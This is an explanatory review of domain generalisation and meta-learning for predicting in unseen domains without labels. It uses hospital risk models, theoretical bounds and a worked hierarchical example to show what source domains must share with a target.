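# Predicting for unseen domains and groups without labelled data: what meta-learning can and cannot do

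## The problem: a new domain and no labels from it

Domain generalisation is a field of machine learning that studies prediction in populations or settings absent from a model's training data. A researcher has records from several places that include the outcome of interest, and wants to predict that outcome in another place where nobody has recorded it yet. Most statistical learning methods assume that past and future data follow the same distribution, and they can lose much of their accuracy when this is false. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, describe an image classifier that recognised people with 99.6% accuracy in the photograph collection that supplied its training images, but with 11.8% accuracy in a different collection. They trace the first formal statement of the problem to 2011 and the task of sorting blood cells into types, where a classifier built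 from earlier patients' samples did not transfer to new patients.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is one family of methods for this problem. It uses the known places to tune how a model learns, in the hope that the tuned procedure will also work in an unknown place.

### One risk model, three hospitals

When an intensive care unit discharges patients too early, some return or die on the ward, but keeping patients too long leaves the unit without enough beds. Three Dutch hospitals use a model that estimates this risk for each patient, with a separate version built from each hospital's own records. Repeating that work for every new hospital is slow and costly, and a small hospital may not have enough records. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, therefore tried a single model. They trained it on the merged records of two large teaching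 hospitals, OLVG in Amsterdam (19,417 patients) and Maasstad in Rotterdam (10,092), then used it to predict return to intensive care or death within seven days of discharge at a third, Amsterdam University Medical Center.

The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not (50% is chance). At the third hospital, the merged model reached 71.1%, compared with 76.5% for a model trained on that hospital's own patients. The merged model also overestimated risk, predicting 8.1% on average when 5.9% of patients had the outcome.

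The error was concentrated in patients recovering from heart surgery, for whom the merged model predicted 6.8% on average and the true rate was 2.2%. For everyone else it predicted 9.3% and the true rate was 9.2%. Within each group the merged model ranked patients almost as well as the local one (75.9% against 77.3%, and 66.6% against 68.1%), so most of the lost ranking ability probably comes from predicting risks for heart-surgery patients that were too close to everyone else's. Maasstad performs no heart surgery, and at OLVG such patients had the outcome about twice as often as at the third hospital, so the source records did not contain the third hospital's rate for them. Dam and colleagues could find the error because they had the third hospital's outcomes. A hospital without its own outcomes could not have checked the 8.1%.

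Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, trains risk models on data from a few hospitals and offers them to others, either as they are or after refitting to local data. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Patel, Crusco and colleagues pooled the outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model and got an AUROC of 0.65, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In one of those tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that the second version reached 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, but every site had first refitted it to its own past patients. Epic had also changed the type of model, so the improvement cannot be attributed to refitting alone. Even after refitting, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at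 another, on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Domains, labels and tasks

A domain is a joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$. In the Dutch case, each hospital is a domain, $X$ is what the record holds about a patient at discharge, and $Y$ is whether the patient came back or died. The joint distribution splits into $P(X)$, which describes the patients a hospital has, and $P(Y\mid X)$, which describes what happens to a patient with given characteristics. Either part can change from one hospital to the next. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) want models from data-rich hospitals to serve rural populations. In *Rural Readiness*, they list causes of such changes, including diet, environmental exposures, genes and even the batch of chemicals used on a specimen.

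Analysts partly decide for themselves what counts as a domain. Researchers have treated each speaker, image style or camera position as one. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) treats each of nine intensive-care databases as a domain, although one of them covers 207 American hospitals. Counting those hospitals separately would give more than two hundred domains from the same records, and the choice matters for any argument that depends on the number of domains.

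A label is the recorded outcome for one individual. Domains with labelled training data are source domains, and the new domain for which someone wants predictions is the target domain. The aim is a predictor $f$ with a small expected loss on the target,

$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_T}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where the loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each wrong prediction. Without target labels nobody can calculate $R_T$, or even estimate it directly.

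Researchers use the word "task" in different ways. *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues, 2023) defines a task as a domain, meaning a distribution of inputs and a distribution of outcomes given inputs, together with a loss function. Londschien and colleagues use the word more loosely, for an outcome that one might predict in any of their databases. Their four tasks are predicting circulatory failure, kidney injury, and the future blood levels of lactate and creatinine. Under the stricter definition, these four outcomes in nine databases would count as thirty-six tasks.

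### Pooled training and meta-learning

The obvious approach is the one Dam and colleagues took: put all the source data together and choose the predictor with the smallest average error. Machine-learning papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, write it as

$$\hat f_{\text{pool}}=\arg\min_f\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell\big(y_{ij},f(x_{ij})\big),$$

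with $N$ source domains and $n_i$ labelled records in domain $i$. This version gives each domain equal weight. Simply merging the files gives each record equal weight instead, so that OLVG, with about two thirds of the patients, would dominate the Dutch model. In both versions the predictor receives $x$ and nothing about the domain that $x$ came from. Pooled training sounds naive, but it is the baseline that any cleverer method has to beat, and Zhu and colleagues collect several studies in which the cleverer methods could not.

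Meta-learning changes what the training procedure optimises. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary learning within one domain: it takes some of the domain's labelled records and fits model parameters $\theta$, following a training recipe $\omega$. The recipe might be the starting values of the parameters, the strength of a penalty on complicated models, or the loss function itself. The outer loop then scores the fitted model on other records from that domain, repeats this for all the source domains, and adjusts $\omega$ so that the scores after fitting improve:

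$$\omega^*=\arg\min_\omega\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L^{\text{meta}}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega),\omega,D_i^{\text{val}}\big)
\quad\text{where}\quad
\theta_i^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta\mathcal L^{\text{task}}\big(\theta,\omega,D_i^{\text{train}}\big).$$

Suppose $\omega$ is the model's starting values. For each source hospital, the inner loop corrects these values a few times using a batch of that hospital's patients, which gives a hospital-specific model. The outer loop adjusts the starting values so that a few corrections are as effective as possible on average. The resulting values are a good starting point for learning about a hospital, but they need not be a good model for any one of them. Some methods replace the inner loop's optimisation with a function, defined by $\omega$, that takes in a whole dataset and returns a fitted predictor in one step, so the computationally demanding part of learning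 happens beforehand.

Standard meta-learning adapts to a new domain by running the inner loop on a few labelled examples from that domain, and here there are none. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024), in *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, identify this as the difference between the usual few-shot work and meta-learning for unseen domains. One solution is to train in episodes, in which the inner loop fits on some source domains and the outer loop scores the result on others that stand in for the unseen target. The outer loop then favours training procedures whose results carry over without further adaptation. Another solution is to give the inner loop something other than target labels, such as the target's unlabelled inputs. Either way, training on the sources helps only if the target resembles them in some respect, which the method cannot guarantee by itself.

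### What "zero-shot" covers

The older meaning of "zero-shot" concerns unseen classes. A classifier that has learned to recognise horses, and has a written description of a zebra as a striped horse, may label a zebra correctly without having trained on any zebra photographs. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) separates this from domain generalisation, where the classes usually stay the same and the distributions change. The Dutch case is domain generalisation, since every hospital has the same two classes, "returned or died" and "did neither".

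Newer papers use "zero-shot" in both stricter and looser senses. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) combines the problems of unseen classes and unseen domains, and also assumes no source-domain data. In *Zero-shot Meta-learning for Tabular Prediction Tasks with Adversarially Pre-trained Transformer* (2025), which covers prediction from tables of data, the term means no further training on the new dataset. That dataset may well include labelled examples, so a hospital with no recorded outcomes could not use a model that is zero-shot only in this sense.

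Here, zero-shot means having no labels from the target for the outcome in question. The term covers very different situations, which fall into a rough order.

| What is known about the target | Example at a new hospital | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A vendor ships one fixed model | Domain generalisation |
| Its unlabelled inputs | Current patients' records, outcomes still unknown | Unsupervised domain adaptation, test-time adaptation |
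| A description of it | Size, region, whether it performs heart surgery | Domain metadata |
| Labels for other outcomes in the same group | Deaths on file, returns to intensive care not | No settled name |
| A few labels for the outcome itself | Fifty discharged patients, followed for a week | Few-shot learning; no longer zero-shot |

Papers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) both reserve "domain generalisation" for training with no target data. But Zhu and colleagues point out that in the original 2011 formulation, the predictor used the target's unlabelled inputs as well as the individual's own $x$. So it is safer to check what information a method needs at prediction time than to rely on what its paper calls it.

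Zhu and colleagues also put part of the ladder into mathematics. They write $D$ for the domain and $M$ for metadata, any partial information about it: the age of the person who labelled a text, a verbal description of an image style, or a batch of unlabelled inputs. They then compare the lowest error rates that any predictor could reach with $x$ alone, with $x$ and $M$, and with $x$ and full knowledge of the domain:

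$$R^*_{\text{pool}}\ \ge\ R^*_{\text{DI}}\ \ge\ R^*_{\text{full}}.$$

Better information never hurts the best possible predictor, but it can hurt a fitted one. For example, if there are only two source hospitals and only one performs heart surgery, a model has just two points from which to learn how a hospital's surgical programme relates to its patients' risk, and it may learn a spurious relationship. The order of the middle rungs isn't fixed either, since a one-line description of a domain could help more or less than ten thousand unlabelled records from it.

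Labels for other outcomes help to the extent that the target's distinguishing features also affect those outcomes. *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning* (2025) provides a loose laboratory analogue using curves that vary in amplitude and phase. The method can predict a curve without any points from it by taking the amplitude from one labelled curve and the phase from another. Its error was about 0.19, compared with 0.06 after adapting to labelled points from the curve itself, and it failed badly when the phase came from a curve too flat to infer it from.

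Londschien and colleagues measured how much outcome labels from the target help. With very few labelled patients from the target, the model trained elsewhere worked best unchanged. With more, refitting it to the local patients worked best, and with very many, the outside data added nothing. For five of their databases, the outside data helped as much as roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients would. For a Chinese children's hospital, it helped only as much as about 100 when the outcome was lactate or creatinine.

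### A numerical example

How much each kind of information is worth is easier to see in a case small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose that the outcome of an individual in domain $d$ is

$$y=a_d+\beta x+\varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is an input, say a severity score. The slope $\beta$ is the same in every domain and already known. The noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1 and covers everything about the individual that $x$ leaves out. The intercept $a_d$ is the baseline of domain $d$. Intercepts have variance 4 across domains, which is the between-domain variance. The source domains and the target are independent draws from the same distribution over domains. The only unknown about the target as a whole is then its intercept $a_T$.

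This is a simple hierarchical model. Hospedales and colleagues regard such models as a useful way to think about meta-learning. Here, the distribution of intercepts corresponds to what the outer loop learns, and a single intercept to what the inner loop learns.

The example's variances make domains matter more than they often do. In the data of Londschien and colleagues, average log-lactate ranges from 0.32 in a Salzburg database to 0.76 in an older Boston one, while the standard deviation among measurements within a single database is between 0.47 and 0.75. Individuals in these data differ much more than databases do, and part of the gap between databases must come from different patients rather than different baselines. The Dutch heart-surgery patients are closer to the example, since much of what went wrong there looks like a shifted baseline. The example leaves out domains where the slope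 differs, so that the same severity score means something else.

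## What the source domains must share with the target

Suppose the four source hospitals in the running example all have a baseline of 10, and the target has a different baseline, $a_T$. The source records do not depend on $a_T$, so they fit a value of 3 exactly as well as a value of 50. Any rule trained on them makes the same predictions in both cases, and its error has no upper limit because nothing restricts how far $a_T$ is from 10. More records from the four hospitals or a better training method would not help.

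The same problem arises with a yes/no outcome, although the error cannot exceed 100%. If a classifier gets 90% of the target's cases right, it gets 10% right on a second target with the same inputs and every outcome reversed. Every classifier averages 50% over such a pair, and the source data give no reason to expect one target rather than the other. Unlabelled inputs from the target would not help, because they are the same in both cases.

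Predicting for an unseen target domain requires assuming some link between it and the source domains. Six assumptions are common, and many methods rely on one or more of them implicitly.

### The domains are independent draws

$$P_1,\dots,P_K,P_T\ \overset{\text{i.i.d.}}{\sim}\ \mu$$

The $K$ source domains ($N$ in the earlier formulas) and the target must be separate draws from the same process $\mu$ that generates domains. Both $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ may differ between domains. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues adopt this model in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) and credit it to Baxter (1997, 2000).

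The motivating case is cell sorting, the problem the field began with. A machine measures several properties of each cell in a patient's blood sample, and an expert marks by hand the cells of the type that matters for the diagnosis. Each patient is a domain. The measurements vary between patients for biological and technical reasons, but nearly every cell type tends to score high or low on the same properties in everyone. A laboratory that sees dozens of patients a day can reasonably assume that tomorrow's patient comes from the same process as the patients in its archive.

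The assumption that the source and target domains come from the same process is harder to defend for hospitals. Hospitals that share data are often large and well funded, while those that need a borrowed model may be small or rural, as in the case that concerns Dwork and colleagues. An analyst can partly check the assumption by comparing groups of sources, such as older with newer or large with small. If their baselines differ clearly, the domains are not interchangeable draws. But comparing sources cannot show that the target came from the same process.

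### The error that remains with any number of sources

Under this assumption the running example has an exact answer. Write each baseline as $a_d=m+u_d$, where $m$ is the average over all possible domains and $u_d$ has variance 4. Suppose each source has so many records that its own baseline is known almost exactly. With no information about the target except $x$, the natural prediction is $\hat y=\bar a+\beta x$, where $\bar a$ is the average of the $K$ source baselines. The error is then

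$$y-\hat y \;=\; u_T\;-\;\frac1K\sum_{d=1}^{K}u_d\;+\;\varepsilon .$$

The three terms are independent and average zero, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances:

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big]=4+\frac4K+1=1+4\Big(1+\frac1K\Big).$$

This is 6 with 4 sources and 5.1 with 40. The $4/K$ term comes from not knowing the average hospital, and it shrinks towards zero as sources are added. The 4 remains however many sources there are, because the target is not the average hospital. So the error never falls below 5, although someone who knew $a_T$ would have an error of 1.

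These figures are averages over targets drawn from $\mu$. With 40 sources, a target whose baseline equals $m$ has an expected error of 1.1, while one whose baseline is 4 units (two standard deviations) from $m$ has an expected error of 17.1.

### Estimating how much domains differ

In practice nobody hands the analyst the number 4, but the sources contain an estimate of it. For each source, average $y-\beta x$ over its $n$ records to get an estimated baseline $\hat a_d$, and then take the sample variance $s^2$ of these $K$ estimates. This is slightly too large, because each estimate also has its own sampling noise, with variance $1/n$ in the example. Subtracting it gives the between-domain variance:

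$$\hat\tau^2=\max\!\Big(0,\ s^2-\frac1n\Big).$$

Suppose four hospitals with 100 records each have estimated baselines of 7, 10, 11 and 12. The mean is 10, $s^2$ is 4.67 and $\hat\tau^2$ is 4.66. When the slope is also unknown, or the hospitals differ in size, analysts usually fit a mixed model, which estimates all these quantities together.

Random-effects meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines separate studies of one question, has a good way to turn this variance into a forecast. Its prediction interval is a range for the true value in a new study, or here for the baseline of a new hospital:

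$$\bar a\ \pm\ t_{K-1}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\frac{s^2}{K}} .$$

The multiplier $t_{K-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution and is 3.18 for a 95% interval from four domains. Some versions use $K-2$ degrees of freedom, which gives a wider interval. The four hospitals give a range of 2.3 to 17.7 for the next hospital. The more familiar confidence interval for the mean is narrower, from 6.6 to 13.4, but it describes the average hospital, so it is the wrong interval to quote for the next one.

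Few domains also make the variance estimate itself unreliable. The table assumes normally distributed baselines, large sources and a true between-domain variance of 4.

| Source domains | Expected squared error | Where 95% of variance estimates fall | Half-width of the 95% prediction interval, if the estimate is exactly 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.004 to 20 | 31 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.3 to 12.5 | 7.1 |
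| 10 | 5.4 | 1.2 to 8.5 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 5.1 | 2.4 to 6.0 | 4.1 |

Dam and colleagues had two source hospitals. With two domains, an analyst can easily conclude that hospitals are practically identical when they are not. With four, the estimate of how much domains differ can still be off by a factor of ten. Both cases assume a single number per domain. A model whose domains differ in many ways needs more domains, as the theorems on sample size make precise.

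### Only the inputs shift

$$P_T(Y\mid X)=P_d(Y\mid X)\ \text{ for every source } d,\qquad P_T(X)\ne P_d(X)$$

Under covariate shift, individuals with the same $x$ have the same distribution of outcomes in every domain, and domains differ only in how common each $x$ is. In the running example, this would make all baselines equal, so the error would fall to 1. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome. Its example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons.

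Images suit the assumption for another reason. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that a person usually produced the label by looking at the image, so the input contains nearly everything that determines the label. Tables of data leave out some of what determines the label. If hospital files omit diet and income, which differ between regions, patients in different regions with identical files can face different risks.

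Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens by training models on census and traffic data from one place and testing them in another. They divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different $P(Y\mid X)$. Among 169 source-target pairs with a loss of more than 8 percentage points, the difference in $P(Y\mid X)$ accounted for over half of the loss in 87% (80% according to the paper's introduction). An income classifier moved from California to Puerto Rico lost 10.3 points, 89% of it because $P(Y\mid X)$ differed, and the difference was largest for college-educated people in business and education jobs. But these settings may be harsher than usual. On five older benchmarks, which train on the largest demographic group and test on the smallest, Liu and colleagues found that $P(Y\mid X)$ stayed mostly the same.

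Sites can also record different things under the same name. *Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites* (2025) lists measurement scales and conventions for reporting outcomes among the differences that reweighting the inputs cannot remove.

With two or more sources, an analyst can check whether people with the same inputs have the same outcomes in each. For medical trials and similar experiments, *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026) gives a formal test of whether a treatment has the same effect at every site on people with the same characteristics. A clear difference refutes the covariate shift assumption among the sources. Agreement among the sources doesn't show that the assumption holds for the target, and even target labels can't fully confirm it. *Weighted conformal prediction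 under covariate shift* (2026) gives a test that compares the distribution of a model's errors in reweighted source data and in a small labelled target sample. It can reject the assumption but not validate it. For example, a test based on the absolute size of errors would miss a shift that turned every overestimate in the sources into an equally large underestimate in the target.

### Some features have a stable, causal relation to the outcome

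$$P_d\big(Y\mid\Phi(X)\big)=P_{d'}\big(Y\mid\Phi(X)\big)\quad\text{for all domains } d,d' \text{, the target included}$$

Here $\Phi$ selects part of the input or computes features from it. This assumption is weaker than covariate shift, because the remaining features may relate to the outcome differently in each domain. The usual justification is that a causal mechanism should keep working when its surroundings change. In animal photographs, for example, the animal's shape determines the label wherever the photo is taken, while the background only happens to occur with certain animals.

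In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt explain that the theory requires the data to include every direct cause of the outcome, and the new domain to differ from the old ones only through interventions on the features. A predictor built on the causes then has the smallest possible worst-case error over all such interventions, however large. When the interventions are mild, a predictor that also uses unstable features can do better.

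Nastl and Hardt then tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, models with all available features were more accurate in new domains than models restricted to causal features. Adding consequences of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, also helped. But the restriction sometimes left very few features. To predict hospital deaths, they counted only 5 of 7,491 features as clearly causal, and such a short list probably omits most of the real causes.

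Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, which examines three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many features labelled causal had the least stable relation to the outcome, while many of the others were stable. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded factors interfered. They also constructed an artificial case in which one causal feature keeps its effect in the new domain while the effect of the others reverses, and the causal predictor performs better there. This supports the theory but does not help someone with an ordinary table of records, who has no list of causes known to be complete. Nastl and Hardt say that their results leave the theory intact but cast doubt on whether its assumptions hold in such data.

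Comparing sources can refute this assumption, but it is hard to say exactly what has been refuted. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example in which sepsis affects 30% of patients at one hospital and 70% at another. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of those without it die, and a risk flag computed from the records is wrong for 10% of patients in each group. Among flagged patients, 79% have sepsis at the first hospital and 95% at the second, so their death rates are 67.6% and 77.3%, even though the disease is exactly the same at both hospitals.

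A different model, in which the flag is always right and the two hospitals give different care, produces identical data. With more patients, we could estimate the gap more precisely but still could not tell which model is true. The absence of a gap does not prove a shared mechanism either, because differences between hospitals can cancel out within each group of similar patients. Shahin and colleagues show that better measurement can resolve the ambiguity, for example by testing every patient with the same assay at each site, provided the test captures all the physiology relevant to the outcome.

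The death rate among flagged patients depends on how common sepsis is, so a rate learned at these two hospitals would be wrong at a third where 10% of patients have sepsis, even though the disease and the flag work exactly the same way there. This is a problem even for someone who only wants predictions and does not need to know which model is true.

### The target is a mixture of the sources

$$P_T=\sum_{d=1}^{K}\pi_d P_d,\qquad \pi_d\ge 0,\quad \sum_d\pi_d=1$$

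Every individual in the target could have come from one of the sources, in unknown proportions $\pi_d$. A new clinic that takes over patients from the areas of two existing clinics might fit, if the outcome depends on where patients live and not on who treats them. The assumption has a convenient consequence. The target error is the same weighted average of the source errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them:

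$$R_T(f)=\sum_d\pi_dR_d(f)\le\max_dR_d(f).$$

This is an argument for minimising the worst source error instead of the average. For the four hospitals with baselines of 7, 10, 11 and 12, predicting with the mean, 10, gives an error of 10 at the first hospital. Predicting with 9.5, halfway between the extremes, lowers the worst error to 7.25 but raises the average from 4.5 to 4.75. The guarantee does not cover a target with a baseline of 15, where the error under this rule would be 31.25.

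A target can also lie between the sources without being a mixture of them. If a target has a baseline of 9.5, its outcomes (after subtracting $\beta x$) cluster around 9.5, whereas an equal mixture of the hospitals with baselines of 7 and 12 has one cluster around each. For squared error, the guarantee covers both cases. The Dutch hospitals break the assumption more seriously, because every mixture of the two sources gives heart-surgery patients OLVG's outcome rate, which was far too high for the target.

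Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, relax the assumption by allowing the target to lie some distance from the nearest mixture:

$$R_T(f)\le\sum_d\pi_dR_d(f)+L\cdot W_1\Big(P_T,\sum_d\pi_dP_d\Big).$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change. The Wasserstein distance here depends on the target's outcomes, so calculating it requires labels. Yeom and colleagues also bound the distance between the features of a held-out source domain and those of the other sources by a training loss plus the diameter of the feature space. No such distance can exceed the diameter, so this bound holds whatever the loss is and does not show that reducing the loss reduces the distance.

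Training for the worst case has brought little benefit in practice. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), which expands the study of census and traffic data, compared 45 methods on 172 source-target pairs. Methods that optimise the worst case over a set of distributions did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of underlying model mattered more than the choice of set. Source data cannot test the assumption, but a target input of a kind that no source contains would refute it.

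### Source and target lie within a bounded distance

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

This is the best-known result in the theory of learning across domains, from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). It applies to yes/no outcomes. The terms $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source and the target. The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest difference between the two domains in how often two classifiers from the chosen class $\mathcal H$ disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target error rates of $h^*$, the classifier in $\mathcal H$ for which that sum is lowest.

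The proof has three steps. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree in the target. That rate is at most their disagreement rate in the source plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate in the source is at most the sum of their source error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. Supposing that the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small is a further assumption.

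In spam filtering, $\lambda$ is plausibly small. Users receive very different messages but mostly agree on what counts as spam, so one good filter should work for everyone. The reversed target from the beginning of this section breaks the assumption that $\lambda$ is small. Its inputs match the source's, so the divergence is zero, but any prediction that is right in one domain is wrong in the other. $\lambda$ is therefore 1, and the bound only limits the error to at most 100%.

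Part of the assumption is testable. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related divergence from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse the classifier does, the closer the domains are by this measure. The method needs inputs from the target, and even with unlimited unlabelled inputs an analyst cannot determine $\lambda$, the lowest combined error that a single classifier in the model class can achieve on source and target. With several labelled sources, an analyst can measure how well one classifier performs on all of them, but this is at best suggestive evidence about the target.

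In general, success in the target domain cannot be guaranteed unless the source and target have similar inputs and a single classifier works well on both. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), shows this for methods that have labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Neither condition is enough alone, even under covariate shift. A common remedy is to give more weight to source records that resemble the target's inputs, but this can greatly improve predictions in one problem and ruin them in another that looks the same from the available inputs.

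Many methods try to make the divergence small by learning features whose distribution is the same in all domains. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case in which the features match and the source error is small, but the classifier still fails on the target. They also prove that when outcome rates differ between domains, matching the features sets a minimum on the combined source and target error. Suppose 10% of patients in one hospital have the outcome and 30% in another. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses only those features flags the same share of patients in each. The gaps between that share and the two true rates add up to at least 20 percentage points. Each hospital's error rate is at least as large as its gap, so the two error rates also add up to at least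 20 points.

### All tasks share a low-dimensional representation

$$\mathbb E_d[Y\mid X=x]=w_d^{\top}\phi(x),\qquad \phi(x)\in\mathbb R^k,\ k \text{ small}$$

One function $\phi$ condenses the inputs into $k$ numbers that matter in every domain, and each domain combines them with its own weights $w_d$. For example, dozens of laboratory values might reflect the condition of a few organs, while hospitals differ in how much a failing kidney adds to a patient's risk. Fitting many domains together gives a far better estimate of $\phi$ than fitting any one alone.

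Even when the domains share a representation, the target's weights $w_T$ are still unknown. This is why work on transferring a shared representation typically assumes at least a few target labels, as Blanchard and colleagues note it does. In the running example, the domains share the representation $\phi(x)=(1,x)$ exactly, with weights $w_d=(a_d,\beta)$. Knowing $\phi$ still leaves the error at 5 or above, because $a_T$ is unknown. A shared representation reduces the number of target labels needed, but with no labels, something else must supply $w_T$, such as an average over draws from $\mu$ or a description of the domain.

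The assumption fails when the target outcome depends on something that no source outcome depends on. If every source hospital treats only adults, training may discard the measurements that matter for infants. An analyst can test the assumption among the sources by learning $\phi$ with one source held out, fitting only $k$ weights on that source's data, and checking whether a model that uses all the inputs predicts much better there. If it doesn't, $\phi$ suits that source, but it could still fail at the infants' hospital.

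### Sufficient conditions that few domains cannot verify

Most methods for unseen domains have a theorem that guarantees success under certain conditions, yet pooled training often performs as well. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the kind of conditions these methods are designed to meet. In the paper's model, every input mixes causal factors, which determine the outcome, with environmental factors, which only accompany it. The aim is a single predictor that is optimal in every domain, seen or unseen.

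They first assume that the input identifies the outcome and that the source domains together cover all values of the causal factors. A predictor that is optimal in every source domain then succeeds everywhere if one of three further conditions holds:

- its features depend only on the causal factors;
- the sources cover every combination of causal and environmental factors;
- it remains optimal after every transformation of the data that leaves the causal factors alone.

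Methods that align features aim at the first condition, methods that seek a relation valid in all domains need the second, and data augmentation relies on the third. None of these conditions can be verified with a handful of source domains, because each involves factors or combinations that the sources may never contain. For example, changing the colours in a photograph is harmless for most objects but makes the label of a traffic light wrong, so one has to know something about the target to tell whether this augmentation is safe.

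A predictor must also meet two other conditions to succeed. It must be optimal on all the source domains, and its features must retain all the information about the causal factors, though they may contain other information too. Vuong and colleagues argue that methods designed to meet a sufficient condition often violate a necessary one. Forcing features to match across domains with different outcome rates raises the source error, as in the example of the hospitals with rates of 10% and 30%. Compressing the features too much discards information needed for the target. On an image collection with four styles, a stronger compression penalty left accuracy on photographs at about 97% but reduced it on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%.

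Their comparison on five image benchmarks supports part of this. Pooled training averaged 63.3%, and five methods that align features or seek stable relations averaged between 61.6% and 62.6%. Averaging a model's weights over the course of training reached 66.9%. Vuong and colleagues attribute this to richer features that are more likely to retain the causal information, but they offer that as an intuition and did not measure it. Their own method, which aligns features only among cases with similar predicted outcomes, averaged 64.6%. They report that it beat every baseline on every dataset, but in their figures without weight averaging, all five other methods scored higher on one benchmark and pooled training scored marginally higher on another.

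The necessary conditions cannot be fully checked either. An analyst can test whether a predictor is near-optimal on the sources, but cannot test whether the features retain all the causal information without knowing the causal factors. The framework also assumes that one predictor can be optimal in every domain. That is reasonable for photographs and sketches of the same objects, but false in the running example, where no single function of $x$ is optimal both for a hospital with a baseline of 7 and for one with a baseline of 12. The census tables studied by Liu and colleagues are often closer to the hospital case than to the photographs and sketches.

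## How many source domains the theory requires

The error of $5+4/K$ in the running example assumes that the analyst knows each of the $K$ source baselines exactly. With $n$ records per hospital, sampling noise adds a third term:

$$5+\frac4K+\frac1{Kn}.$$

The 5 is the error of the best single predictor. The rest is the excess error, which comes from learning that predictor from a limited sample. $1/(Kn)$ shrinks as the total number of records grows, but $4/K$ shrinks only with more hospitals. The excess is 1.0025 with 100 records from each of four hospitals, and still 1.00003 with 10,000 from each. Collecting 400 records from 40 hospitals instead of four, ten from each, reduces it to 0.1025.

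### More records cannot replace more domains

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, prove a similar result for classifiers in general. They assume that the domains are independent draws and that only the inputs shift. For pooled training, the excess error, averaged over possible targets, is then at most of the order

$$\frac1{\sqrt{Kn}}+\frac1{\sqrt K}.$$

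The proof splits the gap between a model's training error and its average error over all possible domains into two parts. The first is the difference between the error measured on the source records and the true error in the same $K$ domains, which shrinks toward zero with more records. The second is the difference between the true error in those $K$ domains and the average over all domains, which would remain even if the analyst knew every source domain perfectly.

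Each part is at most twice a Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available models can fit random labels. For the domain part, each domain gets one random label, as if a coin were tossed for each source hospital. If, for most sequences of tosses, some available model does badly in exactly the hospitals that came up heads, then good results in the source hospitals are weak evidence of how a model will do in the next one.

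| Source hospitals | Records from each | Total records | General rate, without constants | Excess error in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.55 | 1.0025 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.505 | 1.00003 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.21 | 0.1025 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0125 |

The general rate omits constants, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful. The running example improves faster with $K$ because there is only one number to learn.

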